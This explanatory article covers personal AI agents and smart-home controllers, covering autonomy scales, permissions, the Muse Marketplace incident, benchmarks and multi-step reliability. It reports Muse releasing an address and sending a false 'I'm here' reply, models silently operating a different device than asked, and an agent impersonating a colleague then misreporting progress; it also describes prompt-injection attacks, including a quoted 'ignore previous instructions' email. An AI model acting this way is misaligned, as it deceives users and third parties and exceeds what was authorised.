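# Personal AI assistants that act across home and work: scope, capabilities and oversight

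## What a personal assistant that acts is

A personal AI assistant is a program that does work for one person, such as answering email, booking appointments, buying things or running devices in the home. The term covers two different kinds of system. A smart-home controller operates household devices in response to commands or preset rules. For example, it turns off the lights when someone says "turn off the lights". A general-purpose assistant plans and carries out varied tasks across many accounts and devices, in response to instructions such as "get the boiler fixed this week".

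A user can give an assistant an action, such as "Turn off the lights", or a goal, such as "Get the boiler fixed this week". The action leaves little to decide beyond which lights, but the goal leaves open which firm to call, what price is acceptable, who will be home to open the door and what to do if nobody can come before Monday. A user who hands over the goal also hands over most of those choices. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* draws a similar contrast between personal agents and older voice assistants, which relied on predefined commands and a list of supported integrations. Agents also differ from chatbots. A chatbot can help draft an email, while ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

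Several general-purpose assistants reached the public in 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the first preview of Claude Cowork, which works with files and apps on the user's computer, to January 12. Meta launched Muse, an agent for everyday errands and longer-term goals, on September 8. Katie Paul reported for Reuters that Meta modeled it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on September 29, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, a proactive agent for professionals and small businesses, on October 21. By August, Google was describing scheduled work for its agent Gemini Spark. Blaze Media's *What exactly are AI agents, and how much can you trust them?* lists that agent under a later name, Gemini Tasks, along with xAI's Grok Bot.

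### The agent loop

All of these products run on a cycle known as the agent loop, in which a model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action until the task ends. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates it with a user who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip:

1. The model plans. It splits the job into steps: transcribe each photo, find the amount and the vendor, categorise the expense, submit it.
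2. It acts, by sending the first expenses to the company's system.
3. It receives a result. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap.
4. It adjusts. The model has no record of what the cap is, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.
5. It repeats. With the user's agreement it reads the policy, revises the plan and carries on, until the job is done or another question needs the user.

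A fixed script would have failed at the hotel charge. The loop gets past it because the model chooses each step based on the last result, which is also why nobody can list the steps in advance. When the user said "submit my receipts", they didn't know that the job would involve opening a policy document on a shared drive, and the model had not planned that step.

Anthropic names four components that shape what happens inside the loop: the model, the harness (the instructions and limits around the model, such as a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars), the tools, and the environment, which determines the files and websites the agent can reach. A developer or user can set limits in any of them. Training also shapes the loop, especially the pause in step 4, because Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to stop and ask. The company reports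 that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but they suggest that much of the stopping comes from the model, so a user who relies on it is relying on the model to detect when it is uncertain.

### Tools, connectors and memory

A tool is a function the model can call, such as sending an email or unlocking a door. Without one, Claude can read a receipt but cannot file it. A connector links the assistant to an outside account or app. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 applications, and CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports over 6,000 connectors for Duet. Connectors commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets an account's owner grant a program access without giving it the password. The program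 receives a digital token, and the token's "scope" describes the access it carries.

Memory is information the assistant keeps between sessions and uses later. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, a technical guide, separates what an assistant knows about a person from its list of unfinished work, and both from its authority to act. For example, a note that someone prefers afternoon meetings does not establish that a meeting is still needed, and neither the preference nor the need authorizes the assistant to send an invitation. Memory can also contain errors that look like facts. AI Engineer describes a user who had discussed Thailand and Turkey as alternative holidays and visited only Thailand, but whose assistant recorded trips to both.

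Why do such assistants need so much access? Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, give the reason as a short inequality. Let S stand for the user's situation (goals, commitments, deadlines), H for everything the assistant has observed so far, including the user's requests, and A for the action it takes. The assistant's only information about this particular user comes from H, so

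I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity narrows down the other. The assistant's actions cannot track the user's life more closely than its records do. A better model makes better use of the records, but it cannot supply a dentist's appointment that appears in no account it can read. Raising the ceiling takes more observation, and that creates a standing pressure to connect more accounts. The inequality shows nothing about how close any real assistant comes to the ceiling, and Talebirad and colleagues stress that broader observation does not by itself improve the help. Their own evidence is thin, a preliminary account of one person using a prototype over six months.

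An assistant is proactive when it starts work or a conversation without being asked at that moment. The idea predates language models. AI Engineer describes LookOut, Eric Horvitz's 1999 email and calendar assistant. It was designed to weigh the benefit of stepping in against the disruption it would cause, and doing nothing was one of its options. Anthropic's Duet sends a morning briefing drawn from the user's inbox and calendar, and The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that it can also check those accounts again every few hours. Deciding when to interrupt is still difficult. According to CNA, Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misjudge urgency.

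### Breadth, autonomy, initiative and permission

Words like "autonomous" and "always-on" don't distinguish between four properties that a designer can set separately. Breadth is how many parts of a person's life the assistant covers. Autonomy is how much it does between instructions. Initiative is whether it starts tasks without being asked. Permission is what it can technically read or do.

A thermostat has autonomy without breadth, because it can hold a room at 19 degrees all winter with no further instruction but controls only the heating. An assistant that can use email, bank and calendar but needs approval for every step has breadth without autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a similar pair of examples, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, and one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

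An assistant that spends three hours on a trip itinerary but never begins anything by itself has autonomy without initiative. Initiative also differs from permission. One of OpenAI's dots can start research unprompted, but Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* notes that this research is read-only until a later action passes the normal permission checks. Permission can also grow while breadth stays the same. Claude's connector to Microsoft 365 could at first only read and search. On July 7, 2026, Anthropic added tools that let Claude send email, manage calendar events and create files, once an organisation's administrators have enabled them. The connector still covered the same accounts, but an error in one of them could now reach other people.

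### A scale of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, and grade it by the role left to the user. To keep everything else constant, they imagine one agent with the same model and tools at every grade and give it the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

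| Level | User's role | How the request proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and direction. The user can comment, pause it or request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
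| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and contacts the user only when it needs a password, hits a failure it cannot resolve or wants a sign-off on a consequential step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and has one control, an emergency off-switch. |

The consumer assistants of late 2026 fit level 4 best, since Muse and dots both work in the background and return for approval before consequential actions. But no single level describes a whole product, because two actions in the same errand can sit at different levels. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. The scale also doesn't cover actions that an assistant refuses whatever the user says, such as trading stocks in Duet's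 case, which are a matter of permission.

Other scales use "autonomy" to mean something different. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, reproduces one that starts with a system that performs a single automated task, moves up to one that performs a range of tasks, and ends with one that performs all tasks without oversight. This scale mixes breadth with autonomy, so it would place the unsupervised thermostat at the bottom. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the user-role scale to grade companies' internal agents.

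An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it succeeds. Under that test, an agent built to wait for approval and an agent that lacks the skill would both need help, though they call for different remedies.

### Permission and authorisation

Permission is what the assistant's access technically lets it do, while authorisation is what the user meant to allow for the task at hand, which may be much narrower. If the user authorises something the assistant lacks permission to do, such as paying a bill through a read-only bank connector, the usual result is an error message. Trouble comes when the assistant has permission to do something the user did not authorise. A keyboard sale in Toronto in September 2026 is a clear example.

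Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, had listed a Logitech keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars and let Muse, Meta's AI agent, manage his listings. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer named Usman and sent him Robb's address. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports, based on Robb's screenshots, that Usman arrived at about 9:15, Robb's account sent the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, and Usman left at 9:38. Robb was out and didn't know about the sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), Usman, who had brought his wife and daughter, told the Guardian that he thought he had been talking to Robb throughout.

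Robb had granted a permission. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he blamed a standing message setting and had expected another approval before any visit. Gadget Flow's *OpenAI Dots vs. Meta Muse*, a consumer blog post and a weaker source, adds that he tapped "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time" on the approval prompt (a request to accept or refuse a proposed action). That choice created a standing permission, which stays in force until the user revokes it. According to Gadget Flow, it covered every later Marketplace reply, including the pickup address.

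Robb told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never agreed to its release to buyers. Meta could fairly answer that a pickup address is of little use unless a buyer eventually receives it. But Robb had not agreed to this buyer, at this price, on this night. He spelled out that requirement only afterwards, telling Muse "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me", as TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes him. The claim that he was at home is harder to defend, because permission to send replies does not cover false ones. Why Muse did any of this remains unknown, and Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* points out that only a log or an explanation from Meta could settle it.

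Axios reports that Meta lets users limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. But people do not always understand the permissions they have granted. AI Engineer cites a 2022 study by Malkin, Wagner and Egelman in which 23 pairs of participants used a simulated proactive voice assistant. Some participants assumed that continuing rules would expire on their own.

A stranger can exploit the same gap through prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or document that the assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic's example is an email that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the user's last ten emails to an outside address. An assistant with permission to read and send mail has all the access this attack needs.

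### Five questions to ask of any assistant

The same five questions apply to a thermostat, a voice speaker or an agent with a bank connection. The keyboard sale illustrates the kind of answers they get.

1. **What can the system reach?** Muse had Robb's Marketplace messages and his pickup address. It had no way to verify that he was at home.
2. **What may it do unasked?** It could answer buyers, and in practice that extended to agreeing a price and a time.
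3. **What stops it?** The approval prompt could have, but a standing permission removes the later prompts. An automatic check, meaning a separate program or model that allows or blocks each proposed action, is the other common barrier. Meta says Muse has one, and Robb's screenshots do not show why it let the messages through.
4. **Who else is affected?** Usman and his family were third parties, people affected by an assistant they had not chosen to use. He did not know that there was an assistant.
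5. **Can the action be undone?** Robb can list the keyboard again. He also got a negative rating from the buyer, and he has no way to take back his address.

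## Smart-home controllers, from fixed commands to Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

For years, smart-home controllers such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant matched what the user said against a fixed set of commands. Both companies are now switching to large language models to interpret commands, in products called Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. Both kinds of system can carry out a request such as "set the bedroom to 20 degrees", though both can also get it wrong.

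### From a sentence to a thermostat

A smart speaker waits for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", and treats what follows as a command, which speech recognition turns into text. The wake-word detector makes mistakes, and Google promised fewer accidental activations and better filtering of background speech in its June 2026 update, which Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Just Got Massive Updates* (2026) reproduces.

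Next the controller works out which action the text calls for. Developers call the action an intent and its details slots. In "set the bedroom to 20 degrees", the intent is to set a target temperature, and the slots are the place (bedroom) and the value (20). Home Assistant, a home-automation platform, lists its intents in *Built-in intents*. They include turning a device on or off, starting a vacuum cleaner and adding an item to a shopping list, and each has its own slots. The intent for lights, for example, accepts a name, an area, a color and a brightness from 0 to 100. The HassNevermind intent does nothing, so that a user can cancel a request.

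The word "bedroom" in a command could be the name of a thermostat or of a room. Alarm.com's *Smart Home Skill*, a page of example phrases for Alexa users, assumes a thermostat called "Living Room", so "set the Living Room to 76 degrees" picks out one device. In Home Assistant, an action can also target an area or a whole floor, and *Set thermostat target temperature* explains that it then runs on every matching climate device there. One command for a bedroom with a smart radiator and an air conditioner could therefore change the settings on both.

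Alexa then sends a structured message, called a directive, to the software that connects the thermostat. Amazon's *Alexa.ThermostatController Interface 3* gives the directive for "set bedroom thermostat to twenty". Shortened, and with an invented device ID, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "directive": {
    "header": {
      "namespace": "Alexa.ThermostatController",
      "name": "SetTargetTemperature"
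    },
    "endpoint": {
      "endpointId": "bedroom-thermostat-1",
      "scope": { "type": "BearerToken", "token": "..." }
    },
    "payload": {
      "targetSetpoint": { "value": 20.0, "scale": "CELSIUS" }
    }
  }
}
```

By this point, the request needs no further interpretation. The `name` field holds the intent, `endpointId` identifies one particular device, and the temperature has a scale, although the user never said "Celsius". Even for a vague request such as "make it cooler in here", Alexa sends a directive with a specific temperature change, which is minus 2 degrees in Amazon's example.

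If the thermostat's software carries out the directive, it replies with the device's current values. Otherwise, it sends an error. Alexa can also request a state report later. Amazon's sample report gives a target of 20.0 degrees and a measured temperature of 19.9, each with a timestamp. The two values are separate because a thermostat can accept a command long before the room reaches the target temperature. If someone changes the thermostat by hand, its software can also send Alexa a change report without a request, giving physical interaction as the cause.

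### Routines

A routine is a rule with a trigger and an action. The trigger can be a time, such as 10 p.m. on weekdays, or a state, such as a sensor detecting motion on the stairs. The action is an ordinary device command, so a routine that cools the bedroom at night could send the directive above with 17 in place of 20. Home Assistant's timer intent is a small version of the same idea, since it accepts a command to execute when the timer finishes.

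Routines let a controller act without a request at that moment, for example by turning down the heating. But a person chose the trigger and the action in advance, and the controller runs the routine without assessing whether to make an exception.

A rule's condition or its action can be wrong. Suppose a user wants the heating off whenever the house is empty, and writes a rule that turns it off after an hour without motion in the hall. The rule will also turn the heating off when the family is asleep upstairs. It will work as written every night until somebody connects it with the cold bedrooms, because routines do not normally expire on their own.

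### What a controller can reach

A voice platform's access starts with account linking. The user signs in once to the thermostat maker's service and allows Alexa or Google to send it commands. This produces the token in the directive above, which serves as standing permission for later commands.

The next limit is the list of devices, because the platform cannot command a device that is missing from it. In a process that Amazon calls discovery, the connecting software describes each device and the properties it supports. A thermostat might support one target temperature or a range with two, with or without schedules. Google's *Smart Home TemperatureSetting Trait Schema* similarly has each thermostat report its available modes and includes a field for the temperature range.

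Neither limit depends on who is speaking. Voice profiles can identify the speaker by matching a voice to a member of the household, which some requests require. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a test of smart-home systems that can see and hear, includes one kind of request in which a user wants the air conditioner in "my room" turned off. The system has to identify the speaker by face or voice before it can tell which room that is.

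Locks can also require the user to speak a code before the door opens. The code works like an approval prompt for a single action, while the thermostat stays under its standing permission. The code offers modest protection, since anyone within earshot can learn it. A smart-home controller covers a small part of a person's life compared with a general-purpose assistant, which may need access to email, a calendar and a way to pay.

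### Why most failures are visible and small

A fixed command list keeps most errors small. If a controller mishears "bedroom" as "bathroom", the wrong room gets a little warmer and the user repeats the command. Home Assistant's intents can add milk to a shopping list but can't buy it, so a misheard command can't spend money through them. Declared limits catch other errors, such as a request for 200 degrees, which fails because no thermostat offers that setting.

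Most of these failures are also easy to notice and undo. The person who gave the command is usually at home, can see that the light did not come on, and can correct the mistake with another command. The people affected are mostly those who live there. Four kinds of failure are exceptions.

A smart-home controller's mistake can cause harm before anyone notices it, most clearly with a lock. A user on the sofa may not see that the front door is unlocked, and locking it again does not undo a burglary. Heating problems develop more slowly, so a wrong target temperature may go unnoticed for hours. In an empty house in winter, the pipes can freeze before anyone returns.

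Cameras affect visitors and neighbors who never agreed to the system and have no say in its settings. The June 2026 update let Google's cameras describe sounds such as footsteps. For subscribers to Google's advanced plan, face recognition also began using clothing as an additional signal when a person's face is not visible. A camera that has stopped recording is hard to notice because nothing in the room looks different.

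Badly written routines are the fourth exception because they repeat, often while everyone is asleep or out, whereas a misheard command happens once, usually with the speaker nearby. A routine that controls a lock or a heater also carries the risks of that device.

### What changes when a language model chooses the commands

A language model can take over the step that turns a user's words into an intent and slots, so the user no longer has to know the right words. The thermostat still receives a structured command. For the older kind of command, Amazon's documentation says that a user changing a thermostat's mode must say "set the", then the device's name, then "to" and an available mode. The Shortcut's *Your Google smart home speakers are getting Gemini starting today* gives a looser example for Gemini: "I'm about to cook dinner, can you turn on the lights above the stove?"

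Google has extended this to requests that name no setting. Its March 2026 update, reported in Droid Life's *Another Google Home Update Brings Exciting New Features* (2026), lets a user ask for lights in "the color of the ocean". Many blues would do, and a bad choice does no harm. "It's cold in here" also has several reasonable responses, such as raising the thermostat, switching on a heater, or doing nothing because the heating came on five minutes ago. Their consequences differ, since switching on a heater may leave it running in an empty room. With a vague request, the model chooses the setting, which fixed commands left to the user.

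Gemini can also take several commands in one sentence. The paid version of Google's service lets users create automations by voice instead of building them in an app. A model writes the trigger and the action from one spoken sentence, and a mistake in either will repeat whenever the automation runs.

The last change is the link to services outside the house. Gemini for Home can play music from Spotify and YouTube and connects more closely with Google's other products than Assistant did. Such links can help with a request, but they also bring in text that other people wrote. In 2025, researchers showed that prompt injection through the text of a calendar invitation could lead Gemini to operate devices in a home. A controller that only matches spoken sentences against a list cannot turn a calendar entry into a command.

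### Rollout and reliability in 2026

Amazon announced a line of speakers and cameras for Alexa+ in autumn 2025, one day before Google presented Gemini for Home, according to The Shortcut. Google's rollout has been slow. It began in the United States on October 28, 2025, and two weeks later 89 percent of respondents to a reader poll in Android Authority's *Curious when you'll get Gemini for Home access* (2025) still did not have Gemini for Home. Google missed its target of replacing Assistant across its products by the end of March 2026, according to *Google Home* (2026), a report on the European rollout by the German news site GoogleWatchBlog. The upgrade was optional when it reached Germany. Google still labeled Gemini for Home "early access" in its November 2026 release notes.

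Some early users found that Gemini for Home completed requests less well than the assistant it replaced. Google responded in November 2025 by asking them to report each failed request.

Google's later release notes give some idea of what went wrong. Google announced faster alarms, timers and lists in June 2026, then faster timers and alarms again in November. The early November notes, which GoogleWatchBlog published in German, also mention rare cases in which Gemini had set a sleep timer incorrectly. GoogleWatchBlog's *Smart Home* (2026) reports that later that month Google fixed a fault that could make Gemini lose track of a follow-up, so that "turn it back on" might fail after "turn off the living room light". Another fix addressed cases in which users told Gemini to stop the music and it replied that nothing was playing.

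According to the early November notes, Gemini is now more likely to ask a short question, such as "Which bedroom?", instead of guessing when several devices match a request. In a house with two bedrooms, "set the bedroom to 20 degrees" doesn't specify which one, so a guess could heat the wrong room.

These notes come from Google and contain no error rates. They show that the faults existed, but not how many households were affected or how well the fixes work. They do suggest that a system built for free-form conversation had trouble with timers and light switches, which the older system already handled.

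### Tests of language models on household commands

Researchers have measured such errors in simulated homes. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the earliest of the large tests covered here, used 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each and more than 170,000 instructions. Many of the instructions named a device the home did not have or a function the device lacked, and the correct output for these was an error code.

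The team tested 13 models. With no worked examples to follow, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly rejected 79 percent of impossible requests about a single device but carried out only 47 percent of the possible ones. It scored zero on requests that combined several impossible operations. It did catch some of the impossible parts, but a single wrong operation failed the whole request. With four worked examples in its instructions, its score rose to 62 percent. Some of its mistakes were formatting errors, such as quotation marks around a mode's name. The tested models are now old, so these scores are mainly a historical baseline.

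*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added the passage of time. Setting an air conditioner to 25 degrees in the simulator lowers the room's temperature gradually, and the clock can jump ahead to show whether a scheduled action worked. The researchers wrote 600 tasks, half of them impossible, and tested 18 models. The table gives success rates, in percent, for two OpenAI models: GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it answers, and GPT-4.1, which does not.

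| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98 | 82 | 100 | 94 |
| Respond to a vague complaint | 44 | 44 | 80 | 50 |
| Carry out an explicit command | 84 | 88 | 86 | 92 |
| Act at a set time | 50 | 12 | 60 | 100 |
| Act when a device finishes | 46 | 34 | 72 | 92 |
| Make two devices finish together | 34 | 32 | 56 | 44 |

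"Set the bedroom to 20 degrees" falls in the third row, where both models do fairly well, and "It feels sticky in here" falls in the second. GPT-4.1 scores 44 percent in the second row partly because it told lights to change over two or three seconds and the simulator checked them immediately. With a three-second delay before the check, its score rises to 62 percent.

Extra reasoning helps most with schedules, but it takes time. For explicit commands that could be carried out, GPT-5.1 took 79 seconds on average and GPT-4.1 took 23, both too slow to be practical for a light switch.

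Scheduled commands are hard partly because the model gets no useful feedback on them. When a direct command is invalid, the simulator returns an error and the model can try again. More than 40 percent of the successful explicit commands involved recovering from an error this way. For a scheduled command, the simulator confirms only that the schedule exists, and the model receives no error if the command later fails. Seo and colleagues designed the simulator this way because real platforms cannot check a command so far in advance either.

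When the agent was asked to review its own schedules, before and after they ran, it repaired at most 18.5 percent of the failures when one device had to wait for another, and none when two had to finish together. When the system immediately reported that a scheduled command had failed, the agent repaired between 55 and 67 percent. Simple commands are safe largely because errors show up immediately, and a routine created by voice loses that advantage for both the model and the user.

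Newer models still show the same weakness. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices. For tasks that change the home, a model passes only if it leaves every other device alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in an agent loop, had the highest average score of 13 models, at 85 percent. It scored 94 percent on simple commands but 64 percent on automations such as turning on the stair lights when a sensor detects motion.

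The loop had mixed effects. *SMH-Bench* also tested each model without it, giving the model a summary of the whole home and asking for a single answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 61 percent of ambiguous requests without the loop and 91 percent with it, when it could check devices before acting or asking a question. GPT-5.4's score on automations fell from 65 percent to 49 percent in the loop. The researchers attribute such losses to errors that build up over several steps. A loop might therefore help a home assistant more with an ambiguous request, such as "the dining room feels like a steamer", than with writing an automation.

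All three tests put the request into words, but people at home also point at things. Jung and colleagues recorded or simulated 1,632 scenes in which a person might say "turn that off" while pointing at a lamp, or "silence that humming noise". The 16 models they tested did well when the speaker named the device, but much worse when the models had to identify it from a gesture, a sound or the speaker's position.

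### Requests for devices that do not exist

If someone asks to control a bedroom air conditioner in a home that has none, a fixed-command system finds no match and returns an error. A language model may generate output anyway, and what happens next depends on that output.

Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, gave this request to three small open models that could run inside a home without sending data to a company's servers. The largest wrote a command for the nonexistent air conditioner. This mistake is harmless because no device can receive the command and the system can report an error. The two smaller models instead set the living-room thermostat, one to 24 degrees and the other to 26. Both commands were valid, so checking them against the device list would not catch the mistake.

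Larger models make the same substitution. When Seo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that did not exist, it ran the one in the living room instead of telling the user. The command list still blocks only impossible actions, so a model can take a valid action that the user did not ask for.

The three small models did worse with a lock. When asked to "secure the front door", none produced a correct command. Two wrote commands in the wrong form, which would have left the door as it was. The largest wrote a command to unlock the door and then one to lock it.

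*Trail* proposes a system that keeps the closed list and uses a model only to choose from it. The model never writes a command. It answers three multiple-choice questions, about the room, the device in that room and the operation on that device, and the options come from the home's own list. Each question also has a "none" option. For a request s, the system multiplies the probabilities of its choices:

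c(s) = p(r | s) × p(d | s, r) × p(o | s, r, d)

Here r is the chosen room, d the device and o the operation. Each probability depends on the choices before it, and c is the system's confidence in the whole command. The system refuses commands with c below 0.27, a threshold the team set using sample requests.

Suppose someone says "turn on the bedroom fan" in a home without one. The model might give the bedroom a probability of 0.95. Among the bedroom's devices, "none" gets most of the weight and the best real option, the lamp, gets only 0.06. If turning the lamp on then gets 0.9, the confidence is 0.95 × 0.06 × 0.9, or about 0.05, and the system refuses. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

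When the team changed the homes, the device names or the format of the list, Trail got 85 percent of requests right, against 70 percent for an ordinary model of the same size that the team had trained on similar data. On familiar homes, the ordinary model was slightly better, at 90 percent to Trail's 86. When information needed for a command was missing and the right response was to refuse, Trail refused 89 percent of the time and the ordinary model 25 percent. Trail typically responded in about 0.17 seconds on a single graphics card. The team designed both the system and the tests, and all the homes were simulated.

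Vague wording remained a problem. Trail got 99 percent of requests right in HomeBench's original, explicit wording, and 88.5 percent when the wording was colloquial but still complete. When a request stated a goal but no action, the figure fell to 70 percent. In one example, the living room was at 21 degrees and the user asked to "make it a bit warmer". Trail chose the right room and thermostat, but set the temperature to 26, which the thermostat accepts, instead of the expected 22.

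## One household errand done by a controller and by a general assistant

The errand in this section is invented. On a cold Tuesday morning a boiler fails in a house with a smart thermostat and a smart lock. The owner, Ruth, has meetings at the office every day until five. Someone must find the warranty, book an engineer, move a meeting, let the engineer in and pay.

### With a controller

Ruth learns that something is wrong when her thermostat's app shows 13 degrees against a target of 20. She makes every decision about the repair and does most of the work herself. Between meetings she searches her email for the warranty, phones the manufacturer, compares the available times with her calendar and asks her colleagues to move a three o'clock meeting on Thursday. When the engineer rings the bell, she taps "unlock" in the lock's app, and the controller unlocks the door. Later she pays the invoice.

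Newer controllers can do a little more. Amazon advertises that Alexa+ can find plumbers and heating repairers through the listing services Angi and Yelp. According to Amazon's *How to Request Home Services with Alexa+*, the user confirms the service before Alexa sends the request, but must contact the firm directly to change or cancel the appointment.

### With a general assistant

Suppose Ruth instead writes to a general-purpose assistant: "The boiler's broken. Please get it fixed this week." The errand takes about eight steps.

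| Step | Capability | Permission | Reversible? | Who else is affected | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the fault | Compare the room temperature with the target | Read: thermostat | Nothing to undo | Nobody | A log entry |
| 2. Find the warranty | Search email and files, and tell this boiler from the last one | Read: email, files | Nothing to undo, though the assistant has seen private messages | People who wrote to Ruth | A search limited to the installer and the manufacturer |
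| 3. Find a time | Match the firm's free slots with Ruth's week | Read: web, calendars | Nothing to undo | Colleagues named in her calendar | None until there is a proposal |
| 4. Book the engineer | Describe the fault, agree a time and price | Write: messages or a booking form | Partly. Ruth can cancel, but the firm has her address | The firm and its engineer | Ruth approves the firm, time and maximum price |
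| 5. Move the meeting | Choose a new time and word the notice | Write: work calendar | Mostly, at the cost of a second notice | Colleagues, employer | Ruth approves the time and wording |
| 6. Let the engineer in | Match the arrival to the booking | Physical access: front door | No. Locking the door does not undo an entry | Anyone at home, neighbors | A code for this visit, with an alert when someone uses it |
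| 7. Check the repair | See whether the house warms up | Read: thermostat | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Ruth can check the reading |
| 8. Pay | Compare the invoice with the agreed price | Spend: card or bank | With difficulty. A refund may depend on the firm | The firm | Ruth approves the payee and amount |

The oversight gets stricter as mistakes get harder to undo. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) proposes a similar approach for the home, in which lighting runs automatically and door locks need stronger confirmation.

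### What the controller lacks

The errand needs planning because the order of the steps matters. The assistant has to check the warranty first, since the warranty may require the manufacturer's own engineer. It can't move the meeting until it knows when the engineer is coming. A routine could run the same steps in order, but only if Ruth had written it before the boiler failed.

The assistant also has to find information that Ruth did not supply. Her warranty might be attached to an email from the builder who fitted her kitchen, under a subject line that doesn't mention a boiler. A note of the boiler's model in the assistant's memory could shorten the search, but a note about the boiler Ruth replaced two years ago would lead the assistant to the wrong manufacturer.

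Then the assistant has to judge when to ask Ruth. If the warranty has expired and the visit will cost £140, she should decide. But a question sent at 10:15 reaches her in a meeting, and the last slot of the week may be gone by the time she answers. If the assistant never asks, it may spend her money on the wrong firm, but asking about every web page would waste her morning.

The assistant can recover more easily from failures that produce an error. If the slot disappears during booking, the website returns an error and the assistant can pick another. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, found that most of them eventually recovered from explicit errors, though one received 468 rejections before seven commands went through. They did worse when no error prompted them, losing details and leaving out final steps. In Ruth's errand, the final step might be cancelling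 the engineer's door code. If the assistant skipped it, the front door would still work normally, so no error would prompt the assistant to go back and cancel the code.

Finally, the assistant has to keep work and home information apart. Ruth's colleagues need to know that the meeting is moving to Friday, but not that her house is empty until two, and the engineer has no reason to learn which client she is meeting. A controller avoids this problem because it has no access to her work.

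### The arithmetic of eight steps

If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

If each of the eight steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole errand succeeds about 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸). Raising that to 95 percent would require about 99.4 percent reliability per step. But each step in the table may take several tool calls. With five calls per step, the errand takes 40 calls, and 99 percent reliability per call gives it only a 67 percent chance of success.

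Independence means that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at the others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls this assumption "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Steps can share a cause of failure, for example. Suppose the assistant misunderstands the whole job one time in twenty and otherwise does everything right. Each step still succeeds 95 percent of the time, but so does the whole errand, which is more often than independence would predict.

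Steps can also become less reliable as a task goes on. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if steps failed independently, and attributed this to correlated errors. But correlation alone usually makes reliability fall more slowly, as the one-in-twenty case shows. A faster fall suggests that later steps are harder for the agent, perhaps because it has more to keep track of.

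The multiplication also does not account for recovery from failures. If the assistant noticed and repaired half of its failures, each step would succeed 97.5 percent of the time and the whole errand about 82 percent. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks seldom recover from their first mistake and rarely even detect it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced such mistakes through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In an errand of eight equal steps, that falls in the second, the search for the warranty. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. If Ruth's assistant had picked the wrong warranty, such evidence would be a booking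 confirmation that names a boiler she no longer owns. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. A language model annotated the runs.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. No error message would have revealed the mistake. An assistant that wrote to the wrong repair firm could also keep waiting for a reply while the house got colder.

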